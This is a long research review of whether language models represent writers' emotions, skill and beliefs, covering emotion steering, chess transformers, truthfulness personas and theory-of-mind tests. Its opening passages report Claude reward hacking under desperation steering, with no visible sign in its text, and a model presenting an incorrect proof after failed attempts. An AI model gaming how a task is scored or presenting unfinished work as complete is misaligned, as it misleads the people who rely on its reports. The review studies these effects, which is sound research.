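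Desperate people sometimes resort to threats, so C2 predicts this kind of effect. The result also counts against the view that the directions encode only tone. Another experiment, described by Peiris, shows this more clearly. Steering towards desperation made Claude more likely to engage in reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored, even though its text showed no visible signs of desperation.

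Peiris draws a different conclusion, arguing that Claude should have sounded desperate if desperation were the cause. Steering away from calm also increased reward hacking, but in that case the text was agitated, with outbursts in capital letters. She suggests that the directions are a proxy for situations, such as an agent running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so directions derived from emotional stories would partly capture them.

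Peiris also cites as evidence a record of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, attempting a proof that couldn't be completed. The desperation signal rose as the attempts failed and fell when the model settled on a trivial approach. Signals for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers the satisfaction anomalous because the model had achieved nothing, but people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong, so this observation doesn't favour either view.

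Her alternative is still serious, because emotions and situations usually go together in text. But two people can respond differently to the same event. Suppose two passengers are in a small boat in a storm, and one is terrified while the other is enjoying herself. A model that represents only the situation should predict similar remarks from both, while a model that represents each passenger's state should predict different ones. In the second model, steering one passenger's fear should also leave the other's remarks mostly unchanged.

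In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on emotion directions by removing them. They asked two small Qwen models to label tweets as positive or negative. A probe that used only eight emotion directions labelled 88.66% of the tweets correctly in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger. Yet removing those directions lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions did, with the size of the change matched. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, too small to distinguish from chance after correction for multiple comparisons. These models evidently had other ways to reach the answer. Labelling a tweet is a different task from continuing one, though, and we can't infer from models this small how much Claude depends on its emotion directions.

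### Emotions that last

Goldenberg and Gross object to the claim that Claude has "functional emotions". They argue that fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes motivation for as long as the episode lasts. They think the emotion directions in Claude only alter what it generates, as any other feature of the context might, and that Sofroniew and colleagues have found representations of emotional *concepts*. This objection may settle whether Claude has emotions, but it matters less here because representing a writer as frightened doesn't require a model to be afraid itself.

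The objection does bear on one part of the agent-model hypothesis. If a writer's fear lasts through an episode, a good representation of the writer should include that fear throughout. An angry customer who stops to give her order number is still angry, and her next sentence is likely to show it. The evidence on this point is mixed. Peiris describes the representations in Claude as local, meaning that they track whichever emotion is relevant at the moment and don't maintain a persistent state. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate probe for a character's chronic emotion, but it failed. Hollowell reports that the passages to which it responded most strongly had little discernible emotional content, and that Sofroniew and colleagues concluded it had overfitted.

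A model that represents emotion only locally can still use the customer's anger later, because a transformer can attend to earlier sentences again and doesn't have to carry a mood from one sentence to the next as a person does. Its activations might represent only digits during the order number, and it could then retrieve the anger from the key-value cache. Researchers could test this by removing the anger from the cached representation of the first sentence, leaving the current activations unchanged, and checking whether the sentence after the order number becomes more polite.

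## Inferring a chess player's skill from the moves

Researchers can check a model's estimate of a chess player's skill against the player's rating. By contrast, a researcher who decodes anger from a customer's letter usually has only the letter to check the result against. Lichess, a free website that publishes its games, gives every player a rating based on results, and this rating doesn't appear in the moves. A record that begins "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6" shows that each player moved a pawn and then a knight, but not whether they were beginners or masters. Estimating skill should help a model predict the next move, because strong and weak players move differently.

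The best-known rating system, Elo, predicts the average score of player A against player B as

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player with a 200-point advantage should score about 0.76, and one with a 500-point advantage about 0.95. Ratings rise when players beat this prediction and fall when they don't. Lichess uses a more recent system, Glicko-2, but its ratings mean much the same thing.

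Some chess programs receive the players' ratings as input. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) put a token for each player's rating at the start of every game. Each token blends a "weak" token for a rating of 500, roughly a beginner's, with a "strong" token for 3,000, a top professional's, so a player rated 1,750 gets half of each. A model trained this way can imitate players of different strengths without having to infer skill from the moves, so researchers have to leave the ratings out to test whether a model infers skill by itself.

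### Reading the rating from the game

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. He didn't give them the rules, the board or the ratings. They learned to play reasonably well, and more than 99% of their moves were legal. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the models weren't reciting old games. A linear probe read the contents of each square from the larger model's activations with 99.6% accuracy.

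Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's exact rating. It was wrong by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The gap was small because most games in the data had ratings between 1,550 and 1,900, so a guess near the middle was usually close. He therefore switched to the easier but more informative task of classifying White's rating as below 1,550 or above 2,050, and tested the probe between turns 25 and 35. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 88.6% on the smaller, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% on copies with random parameters.

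Training therefore accounts for about 20 percentage points. The untrained copies still did fairly well, which suggests that some signs of skill are easy to detect in a game record. For example, stronger players may choose different openings. Karvonen doesn't compare the probe with a simple classifier that counts moves, so it is unclear how close such a classifier would come to 90.5%. The missing comparison matters less here than it did for emotions, because he also changed the models' estimates of skill.

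### Adding skill to the model

Karvonen made a skill vector from the difference between a model's average activations in 2,000 high-level games and 2,000 low-level games, measured between turns 25 and 35. He then added or subtracted this vector to steer the model as it played against Stockfish, a chess program set to its weakest level (a rating of about 1,300). Each figure below comes from 5,000 games, with draws counting as half a win.

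| Model and starting board | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The losses after subtraction are weak evidence on their own, since almost any disturbance could make a model play worse, but an accidental improvement is much less likely. On standard boards the improvement was small, perhaps because players in the training games had an average rating of 1,690, a level the models could not reach. A model that already can't work out the moves of players at that level has little to gain from predicting stronger ones.

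When games began with 20 randomly chosen moves before the model took over, the larger model's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Adding the vector recovered about half of this loss. Karvonen thinks the model infers that the players are weak, because good players don't open a game with nonsense, and so predicts weak moves. To check, he ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low skill. The model could apparently play much better than it did, but it was trained to predict what comes next in a game record rather than to win.

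This is close to what C2 predicts, with skill in place of a belief or a desire. It is less clear that the vector represents a *player*, because Karvonen compared high-level games with low-level ones, not the two players within a game. The vector might instead represent the standard of the game, or just how sensible the moves have been so far. The same question arose about whether a model attaches fear to Ann or Ben. Testing the model on games between a master and a beginner would help answer it, because a model that represents each player's skill should predict good moves only from the master.

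### A simulated beginner that still sees the threat

When a model predicts a beginner's mistake, it might have lost track of what the beginner overlooks, or it might still have that information and not act on it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these possibilities in Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the move a human would make in a given position. Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as input, in 11 categories from below 1,100 to 2,000 and above. The study therefore shows what a network may do with a skill level once it has one, but it is not evidence that models estimate skill.

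The researchers collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but chooses the best move at some higher rating. They define a blunder as a move that lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points compared with the best move. They then trained probes for 172 facts about a position. Most of these facts are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others are about king safety or tactical patterns such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once.

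Average probe accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating. Probes trained on Maia-2's states at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate on its states at the lowest. So when Maia-2 simulates a beginner, its state still encodes that the queen is under attack, even when it predicts a move that leaves the queen there.

I find this result less surprising than it first appears, because all 172 facts follow from where the pieces are, and Maia-2 receives the whole board whatever the rating. Part of the network also processes the board before the rating has any effect. A network that only passed the board along in a convenient form would also give stable probe accuracy, and Jiao and colleagues don't report what probes can read from an untrained copy. Their attempts to get better moves out of the low-rated states are more informative.

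In one experiment, the researchers retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which converts the model's final state into move probabilities. They trained a separate layer for each of 71 facts, using positions in which the best move dealt with that fact, for example by defending a threatened piece. At ratings below 1,200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The starting figure is low because the researchers had selected positions where the lowest-rated version blunders. Even so, a linear layer can only combine information that is already in the state, so the low-rated states must have contained most of what was needed. Layers trained only on the highest-rated states did almost as well, reaching 80.0% at ratings below 1,200.

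A retrained output layer is another probe, which predicts moves instead of facts, so it can't show that the original layer could use the information. Jiao and colleagues therefore also kept the original layer and amplified internal features associated with each fact. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it to only 16.3%. Maia-2 can evidently use the retained information when the features are strong enough, though much of the gap remained.

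Jiao and colleagues draw limited conclusions. The facts they studied concern the current board, so they don't show whether the simulated beginner also keeps an expert's ability to plan several moves ahead. The experiments also don't locate the mechanism that makes Maia-2 play worse at low ratings, and the researchers don't claim that language models work in the same way.

Maia-2 is a clear case of simulating what an agent does without reproducing the agent's state. A beginner who leaves her queen under attack has often not noticed the attack, but Maia-2 predicts her move from an internal state that represents it. This makes sense because one set of parameters has to serve players of every strength, and the network needs to detect threats to predict the strong ones. Discarding the threat for weak players would take extra computation without changing the predicted move.

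This affects how we should read C2. If a variable for a writer's state only has to change the text as the writer's real state would, Maia-2's rating does that for chess moves. If the network also has to go through the same steps as the writer and lack the knowledge she lacks, Maia-2 seems to fail. Andreas needs only the weaker reading. But someone who uses a model to simulate a struggling pupil may need the stronger one, as Jiao and colleagues point out, because a simulation can make a novice's mistakes for reasons no novice has. They also warn that a model's weak performance in one context may understate what it could do in another. Similarly, an assistant might represent what a user wants without acting on it.

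### Whether prediction takes more than the writer has

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) gives a more general reason to expect models to differ from the people they predict. Some text is much easier to write than to predict. Someone can multiply 89 by 97 and write down the product, 8,633, followed by the two factors, but a reader has to factorise 8,633 to predict the next number. With large enough primes, nobody knows a practical way to factorise the product.

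Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. An actress who knows a man well enough to predict his errors can perform them without being equally prone to error herself. He concludes that predicting human text is a harder task than being a human, so a model's ability needn't stop at the level of the people who wrote its training data. He would also be surprised if a system trained on such a different task ended up thinking as humans do.

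In the comments on the essay, the researcher Jan Kulveit accepts that the task has no ceiling at the human level but denies that this shows what any real model will learn. Models have limited computation and must use it where it improves their predictions most. Random mistakes are hardly worth trying to predict, but the simplest way to predict systematic ones is often to imitate the process that produced them. A teacher who knows that ½ + ⅓ is ⅚ might still predict a pupil's answer of ⅖ by following his rule of adding the tops and then the bottoms. A model could likewise reproduce part of a writer's reasoning and still have better knowledge available, so I don't think Kulveit's point conflicts with the results from Maia-2.

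In the same comments, Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, asks whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict people or *by* predicting them. It could directly forecast how a news story will end, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story and then adopt that person's conclusion. If the second method works better, much of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. Christiano also doubts that the difficulty of perfect prediction tells us much about models that are nowhere near perfect. He imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which the opponent's move is visible but encrypted. Playing it perfectly would require breaking the encryption, but a program could win a third of its games by choosing moves at random.

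Maia-2 behaves rather like Yudkowsky's actress, but it was trained on games by players rated above 2,000 as well as by beginners, so its knowledge could have come from the strong players. A fairer test would use a model trained only on weak players' games.

### Outplaying the players in the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran this test with 50-million-parameter transformers. They trained one on Lichess games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500, again without including the ratings. The first two models played at about 1,500, well above any player in their training games. The third played no better than the best players in its training games.

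The improvement depended on how the researchers chose moves from the models' predictions. Sampling has a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a program picks each move as often as the model's probabilities dictate, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one. Only low temperatures produced play above the level of the training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that this had to be so under simple assumptions. If k players are equally likely to have made any given move, a perfect predictor learns the average of their behaviour, and its expected reward is

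R(average) = (1/k) Σ_i R(player i) ≤ max_i R(player i).

An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so a program that samples faithfully can't outplay the best player.

Low temperature changes this by making the program favour the most probable move, as in a vote. If ten players each find the right move in a position 40% of the time, and otherwise make one mistake that no other player makes, the average gives the right move a probability of 40% and each mistake 6%. At a temperature near 0, the program plays the right move every time. If all ten players favoured the *same* mistake, it would have a probability of 60%, and the program would always make it.

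This would explain why the third model didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles one rated 1,500 who makes additional random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500 player and a 2,000 player. Consistent with this, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits. The benefit of voting also varied between positions. In games by the model trained on players rated up to 1,000, low temperature improved the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, as we would expect if it mainly prevented occasional blunders.

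So a model can outperform its sources, as Yudkowsky argued, although not by solving problems that none of them could solve. Zhang and colleagues say their results are evidence only of errors cancelling out, not of new abstract reasoning. The explanation does not require the model to know anything about individual players, and such knowledge could be a disadvantage. If the model recognised which of the ten players was playing, it would give that player's favourite mistake a probability of 60%, and low temperature would then select the mistake. A model that infers only a rough level of skill can still pool players at that level, so voting is compatible with Karvonen's finding, but the two effects work against each other when the players are weak.

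Inferring something about the source can also help. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to be responsible for every move, and Zhang and colleagues note that a model might do better than its sources without low temperature if some sources were more likely than others in particular cases. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, develop this idea under the name of skill selection. For two writers a and b, they show that it requires

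E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r_a(x) is how well a does on subject x and g(a|x) is the probability that a text on x comes from a. In other words, people must tend to write about what they know. Lawyers write most legal text, so a model that predicts it well will mostly follow lawyers. It could do this by recognising the subject alone, without representing the writer as a lawyer.

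Abreu and colleagues tested the simpler voting effect on invented facts, using GPT-2 and simulated experts who made independent errors. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. They also describe how a model could combine facts that no single writer knows together. One writer might know which country a singer was born in, and another might know which currency that country uses. A model that learned both facts could then name the currency of the singer's birthplace. A model may therefore lack some facts that a writer knows and know others that she doesn't.

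### Wanting to lose

These chess experiments concern skill, which is a trait rather than an intention. Nearly all the players in the Lichess records are trying to win, and their ratings measure how good they are at it. Players also form more specific intentions, such as trapping a queen, but none of the experiments included labels for these. Most such intentions wouldn't be communicative in Grice's sense, because a player who sets a trap hopes the opponent won't recognise the intention.

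Ability is part of what an agent model may represent, and there is fairly good evidence that Karvonen's models inferred it. But C1 is about beliefs, desires and intentions, and the same move can reflect very different ones. A father who deliberately leaves his queen where his small daughter can take it makes the same move as a beginner who hasn't noticed the danger. A model that represents only skill would predict the same play from both. It would be wrong if the daughter then left her own queen undefended, because the beginner would probably take it and the father would deliberately move another piece.

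## Telling the writer's beliefs from characters' beliefs and from the facts

The father who gives away his queen knows that it is under attack, and the beginner doesn't. The board is the same in both games, so a model that recorded only the position would represent nothing about what either player believes. With ordinary text, it is easy to mistake a representation of the facts for a representation of someone's beliefs, because most people's beliefs about everyday matters are true. For example, a probe for what a writer believes about the weather could succeed just by detecting the weather. We can therefore tell whether a model represents a belief or the fact only in cases where the believer is wrong, and whose belief it represents only in cases where people disagree.

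Psychologists rely on this in false-belief tasks, which ask someone to predict what a mistaken person will do. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, give language models stories of this kind. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. If Noor doesn't see the swap, she will still believe the pitcher contains oat milk.

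The story separates Noor's belief from the facts, but it doesn't involve the writer. Suppose the coworker writes a report of the incident that evening. The next day, a letter arrives from the supplier, who had filled some almond cartons with soya milk by mistake. There are now three answers to the question of what was in the pitcher:

| Whose answer | Contents of the pitcher | What it helps to predict |
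|---|---|---|
| The facts | Soya milk | Whether a customer with a soya allergy falls ill |
| The coworker, who wrote the report | Almond milk | What the report says next |
| Noor, a character in the report | Oat milk | Which customer she serves |

A model that has read both documents represents the coworker's belief only if something in its activations stands for almond milk *according to the coworker*, whatever else it has recorded about soya and oats. C2 is the further condition that changing this representation should change the rest of the report, but not Noor's behaviour or the customer's allergic reaction.

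### The contents of a beaker

Andreas's main evidence about belief comes from experiments by Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They took BART and T5, transformers with an encoder that turns the input into activations and a decoder that generates text from them, and trained both further on two kinds of document. Alchemy documents list the contents of beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld documents are transcripts of a text adventure in which a player explores rooms and handles objects. If the player takes a key from a chest that contains nothing else, the chest is now empty, although this isn't stated in the transcript.

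A linear probe on T5's activations labelled every fact correctly for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects in TextWorld. Always choosing the most common state would have scored 81.8%, and a probe on a network with random parameters scored 74.5%. For the beakers in Alchemy, the probe scored 75.5%, compared with 62.7% for assuming that their contents never changed. It got whole situations right much less often, in 53.8% of cases in TextWorld and 14.3% in Alchemy. Most of the information came from the models' original training on general text. T5 scored 94.3% in TextWorld even without the further training, while the best network trained only on TextWorld scored 81.2%.

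The probe could best read a beaker's final contents from the words that had described its *initial* contents. This made it possible to edit one beaker at a time:

1. Encode a description of the beakers followed by an instruction that empties the first.
2. Encode the same description followed by an instruction that empties the second.
3. In the first encoding, replace the activations for the words describing the second beaker with those from the second encoding.
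4. Have the decoder generate the next instruction.

The mixed encoding should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty, which neither text describes. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions generated from the mixed encoding were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed encodings. With BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. Andreas later wrote that the edited models never produced an instruction to pour out a beaker edited to be empty, but in the original results only 84.5% of T5's instructions and 64.8% of BART's were consistent with the second beaker being empty.

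These experiments are good evidence that a model can keep track of a situation the text describes only indirectly, and that it uses this record to choose its next words. But the Alchemy documents can't show that the record represents anyone's beliefs. They give the full contents of every beaker at the start, and each instruction has a fixed effect, so the writer's beliefs, a careful reader's conclusions and the actual contents of the beakers always match.

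TextWorld comes a little closer to separating them. The probe had to label some facts as unknown, such as whether an old key fits a door that the player hasn't tried. The game already has an answer that the player doesn't know, so the player's knowledge differs from the facts. Li and colleagues describe their target as a listener's knowledge, and Andreas treats it as a belief. However, the labels include gaps in the player's knowledge but no false beliefs, and they treat the reader as knowing exactly as much as the player.

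Andreas could reply that a reader often knows the described world only through the writer's description, so a representation of that world is a representation of what the writer believes. This is reasonable for a sincere writer whose account nobody contradicts. In the dispute over the milk, though, a model would have to keep separate records of what the coworker and the supplier believe, and the beaker experiments don't test whether it can. A test could use a laboratory notebook whose owner doesn't know that a colleague emptied the second beaker overnight. A model that tracks each writer's beliefs should still predict that she will write about pouring from that beaker, but not that her colleague will.

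### Writers who tell the truth

Real collections of text contain text by many writers with false beliefs. TruthfulQA, a set of questions by Lin, Hilton and Evans, covers urban legends and common misunderstandings for which the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas reports that larger models gave more wrong answers to these questions than smaller ones when given an ordinary question-and-answer prompt.

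One explanation is that the models could not tell true answers from false ones and repeated what people say most often. Another is that they could, but nothing in the prompt indicated that the writer was truthful. To decide between these explanations, the researchers tried one prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith and another that contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Neither prompt contained any information about the test questions. The professor prompt raised the share of true answers from roughly 38% to 58%, and the conspiracy prompt reduced it to less than 20%. So the models must have had some way to tell true answers from false ones, although they still got 42% wrong with the professor prompt.

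Andreas treats this as inferring a *desire*, because the prompt describes someone who wants to inform people. But professors also tend to know more than other people. Someone who repeats a myth may sincerely believe it or may be trying to sell something, and the prompts don't separate these possibilities. The share of true answers would change in the same direction whether the model inferred how much the writer knows or how much they care about the truth.

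*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* proposes how a model could tell true answers from false ones without labels. Writers who are accurate on one subject tend to be accurate on others and may share a formal style or common beliefs. A model could group them into a truthful persona, infer from a passage whether its writer belongs to the group, and predict the rest of the text accordingly. The arithmetic experiment with new agents, described earlier, tested whether this can happen in a small artificial world. The researchers also looked for a truthful persona in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model.

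First, they tested whether a linear probe could predict, before Alpaca began answering a question, whether its answer would be true. The probe's best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%. This was above chance, but not by enough to suggest a very clear persona. The researchers think the probe may detect the style of a question or a false assumption in it. For example, we can infer a lot about someone who asks "Which vaccine contains the microchip?" Alpaca may represent that person, or it may only have learned which words tend to precede false statements. As with the emotion stories, a classifier given only the words would be a useful comparison.

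The researchers then trained copies of Alpaca on true or false answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the rest. As a control, they also trained copies on ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of true answers.

| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
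| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Learning that blood type doesn't determine personality can't teach a model that one cold day is little evidence about the climate, so the improvement on unseen questions suggests that training changed a general tendency. The improvement also appeared when the researchers left entire categories, such as health and law, out of the training questions. But they note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the correct answer, so a model could improve by becoming more contrary. The last column is a partial check on this, and there the gain from training on true answers is only about 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 on each figure. The 23-point drop after training on false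 answers is much clearer, so Alpaca seems to have learned a general tendency to answer falsely more reliably than one to answer truthfully.

Another experiment in the arithmetic world is closer to a false-belief test. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. Given 3 and 2 and an operator that meant addition, a truthful agent might answer 5, while an agent who took it to mean subtraction would answer 1. Probes were applied to the network at the equals sign, before it answered, on equations with an operator that these agents had never used in its training data. For the least truthful agent, a probe recovered the true answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the answer to an unrelated operation. For the most truthful agent, another probe recovered the false answer 79.3% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the unrelated one. The network appears to have computed both answers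 and then selected the one that fit the agent, much as Maia-2 retained information about the threat to a queen while predicting that a beginner would overlook it.

This is the clearest separation so far between what a writer would say and what is true, but the setup was simple. Each operator had only two meanings and a token identified the agent, so the network never had to infer who was writing. The persona also groups writers by accuracy rather than sincerity, so a liar and an honest believer in the same myth would belong to the same group. The network has no source of truth outside its training text, so if everyone in the truthful group shared a mistake, the persona would not help the network identify it as false.

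### Learning more from reliable sources

A model might also learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained the model on questions and answers about them, such as what "xyz" did for a living. They also included definitions stating who each alias stood for, each beginning with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag agreed with the answers, so if the definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers said that xyz was a queen, while definitions with the second tag never agreed with the answers.

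The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. These definitions were equally accurate under both tags, but the model afterwards answered questions better about people whose definitions had the tag that was reliable in the first round. The first round of training had changed how much the model learned in the second. In another version, each tag kept its usual reliability for 95% of the people in the first round. The model tended to go by the tag even for the other 5%, where the answers contradicted it.

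The effect was small, and one result remains unexplained. When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They used only artificial data, so the experiment doesn't establish how much a model's reliance on a real source depends on that source's past accuracy.

The experiment is less relevant to the agent-model hypothesis than its subject suggests. An agent model has to connect a claim with the writer who makes it when predicting what that writer will say. But when the language model was answering a question, a linear probe could not tell which tag had introduced the alias, at least with the definitions in their usual word order. The model was therefore probably not recalling the source and judging its reliability. More likely, the reliable definitions had affected it more strongly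 during training.

### What Noor believes

Researchers have directly tested whether a model connects beliefs with characters. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the activations of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true to an all-seeing spectator, and another to predict whether the main character would believe it. Probes on many heads could predict the spectator's view. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

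Word counts can't easily explain accuracy that high. Each story has four versions, which combine two endings (Noor sees the swap or doesn't) with two statements (oat or almond). The statement matches Noor's belief in two of them (almond if she saw the swap, oat if she didn't). Together, these two versions contain exactly the same words as the other two. A linear classifier based on word counts must therefore give the two pairs the same total score, so it can't place both members of one pair above its threshold and both members of the other below it. At best it gets three of the four versions right, or 75%. The same limit applies to averaged word vectors. Accuracy above 80% requires combining what Noor saw with the content of the statement. But the excess over 75% is small, and these were the best of a great many heads, so luck may account for some of it.

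To test whether the models use this information, the researchers pushed the activations in the direction that corresponds to "the character believes it, but it is false" and asked the models what characters believed. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last column counts only the stories for which a model answered correctly in both versions.

| Model | Character saw the change | Character didn't see it | Both versions correct |
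|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unchanged | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random push | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, belief push | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, unchanged | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random push | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief push | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Without the push, Mistral usually answered with the true state of the milk, whatever Noor had seen. The push made it much better at taking her view into account. DeepSeek's result looks similar in the middle column, but the push seems mostly to have made it prefer the outdated answer, even when the character had seen the change. The correct answer changes between the two versions of a story, so a model that gives the same answer to both will be right about exactly one. The last column shows that DeepSeek was right about exactly one version in 46% of stories before the push and 61% after it.

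The direction that the researchers found using questions about belief also affected predictions of what characters would *do*. When the character hadn't seen the change, the direction raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 48% to 57%. This is some evidence that a model reuses a variable across tasks, as we would expect if the variable represented a belief.

Later in 2024, Bortoletto and colleagues extended this work to more models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, they found that representations of belief improve with a model's size and with instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The representation of other people's beliefs changed with the wording of the prompt, even when the change should have made no difference, while the all-seeing view was fairly stable. Both models that Zhu and colleagues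 studied had also gone through instruction tuning, so their results don't show how much a model learns about belief from predicting text alone.

The "self" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper is the all-seeing spectator, whose view they identify with the model's own. That view could equally be the narrator's, since the spectator knows only what the narrator says. The narrator in these stories is always right, unlike the coworker who wrongly reports almond milk. The experiment can therefore separate a character's belief, such as Noor's, from the facts, but it can't separate the writer's belief from them.

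### Inferring a belief without applying it

A model that represents a character's belief should also use that representation to answer ordinary questions. Models had early successes on false-belief stories, but in 2023 Tomer Ullman reported that small alterations to the standard tasks could make them fail. For example, we might make Noor's pitcher glass and have the coworker replace the milk with orange juice. The story still looks like a false-belief task, but Noor would see the change. A model that had only learned how such stories usually end would answer that she still expects milk.

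Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote a larger and more varied test. ("ToM" is short for theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others.) It has 1,147 two-sentence stories, such as one in which a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips and Mary carries it to the supermarket cashier. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to work out for itself that Mary can't see through the can. Three questions follow. Is Mary aware of the mould? Will she pay or report it? If she pays, was that reasonable? Guessing would score 50% on each. The current version of the paper covers 21 models, including these:

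| Model | Awareness | Next action | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o did far worse than chance at judging whether the action was reasonable. It evidently judged Mary by what the *reader* knows about the chips. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, when he would more likely offer to help carry the toolbox. This resembles what Zhu and colleagues found inside Mistral, where the facts were easier to read than the character's belief and usually determined the answer.

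The gap between the first column and the others may be smaller than it looks. The main character is unaware in every story, so the correct answer to the first question is always "no", and a model that tends to say "no" will score well even if it doesn't understand the story. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, scored 91.8% on this question, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored only 62.1%. The stronger models' high scores probably do reflect an ability to infer what people know, but this question alone isn't enough to establish that.

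Gu and colleagues also tried reminding the models of their own answer about awareness. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgements. GPT-4o's rose to 82.8% on actions and 42.2% on judgements. Asking the models to think step by step helped much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could apply the information once it was in the prompt. Without the reminder, it may have inferred Mary's ignorance but not used it, which would be C1 without C2, or it may have inferred it only when asked. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because the reminder supplies the inference.

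The newest model in this comparison, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so these scores don't show the limits of the strongest models in late 2026. The weaknesses of the tests are a more lasting concern. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that success at literal theory of mind (saying what somebody believes) doesn't always carry over to functional theory of mind (acting accordingly). *OmniToM* (2026) points out that even a correct answer doesn't show that a model has tracked what each person believes, so it asks models to set out all the beliefs that matter to what happens in a story, including those that come from memory or from what somebody else said.

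Another problem is that models have probably seen the standard tests in their training data. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) tries to avoid this with an unfamiliar team game. The model plays alongside other characters in a room and has to keep track of what each of them knows and whether they know something it doesn't.

Most false-belief tests are also narrow in subject. *ToMATO* (2025) notes that they mainly concern where objects are or what other people believe. But people are often wrong about one another's feelings and intentions too. A customer may write a furious letter because she thinks a shop ignored her on purpose, when her first letter got lost. Predicting her next sentence requires representing a false belief about somebody else's intention, which tests about objects don't measure.

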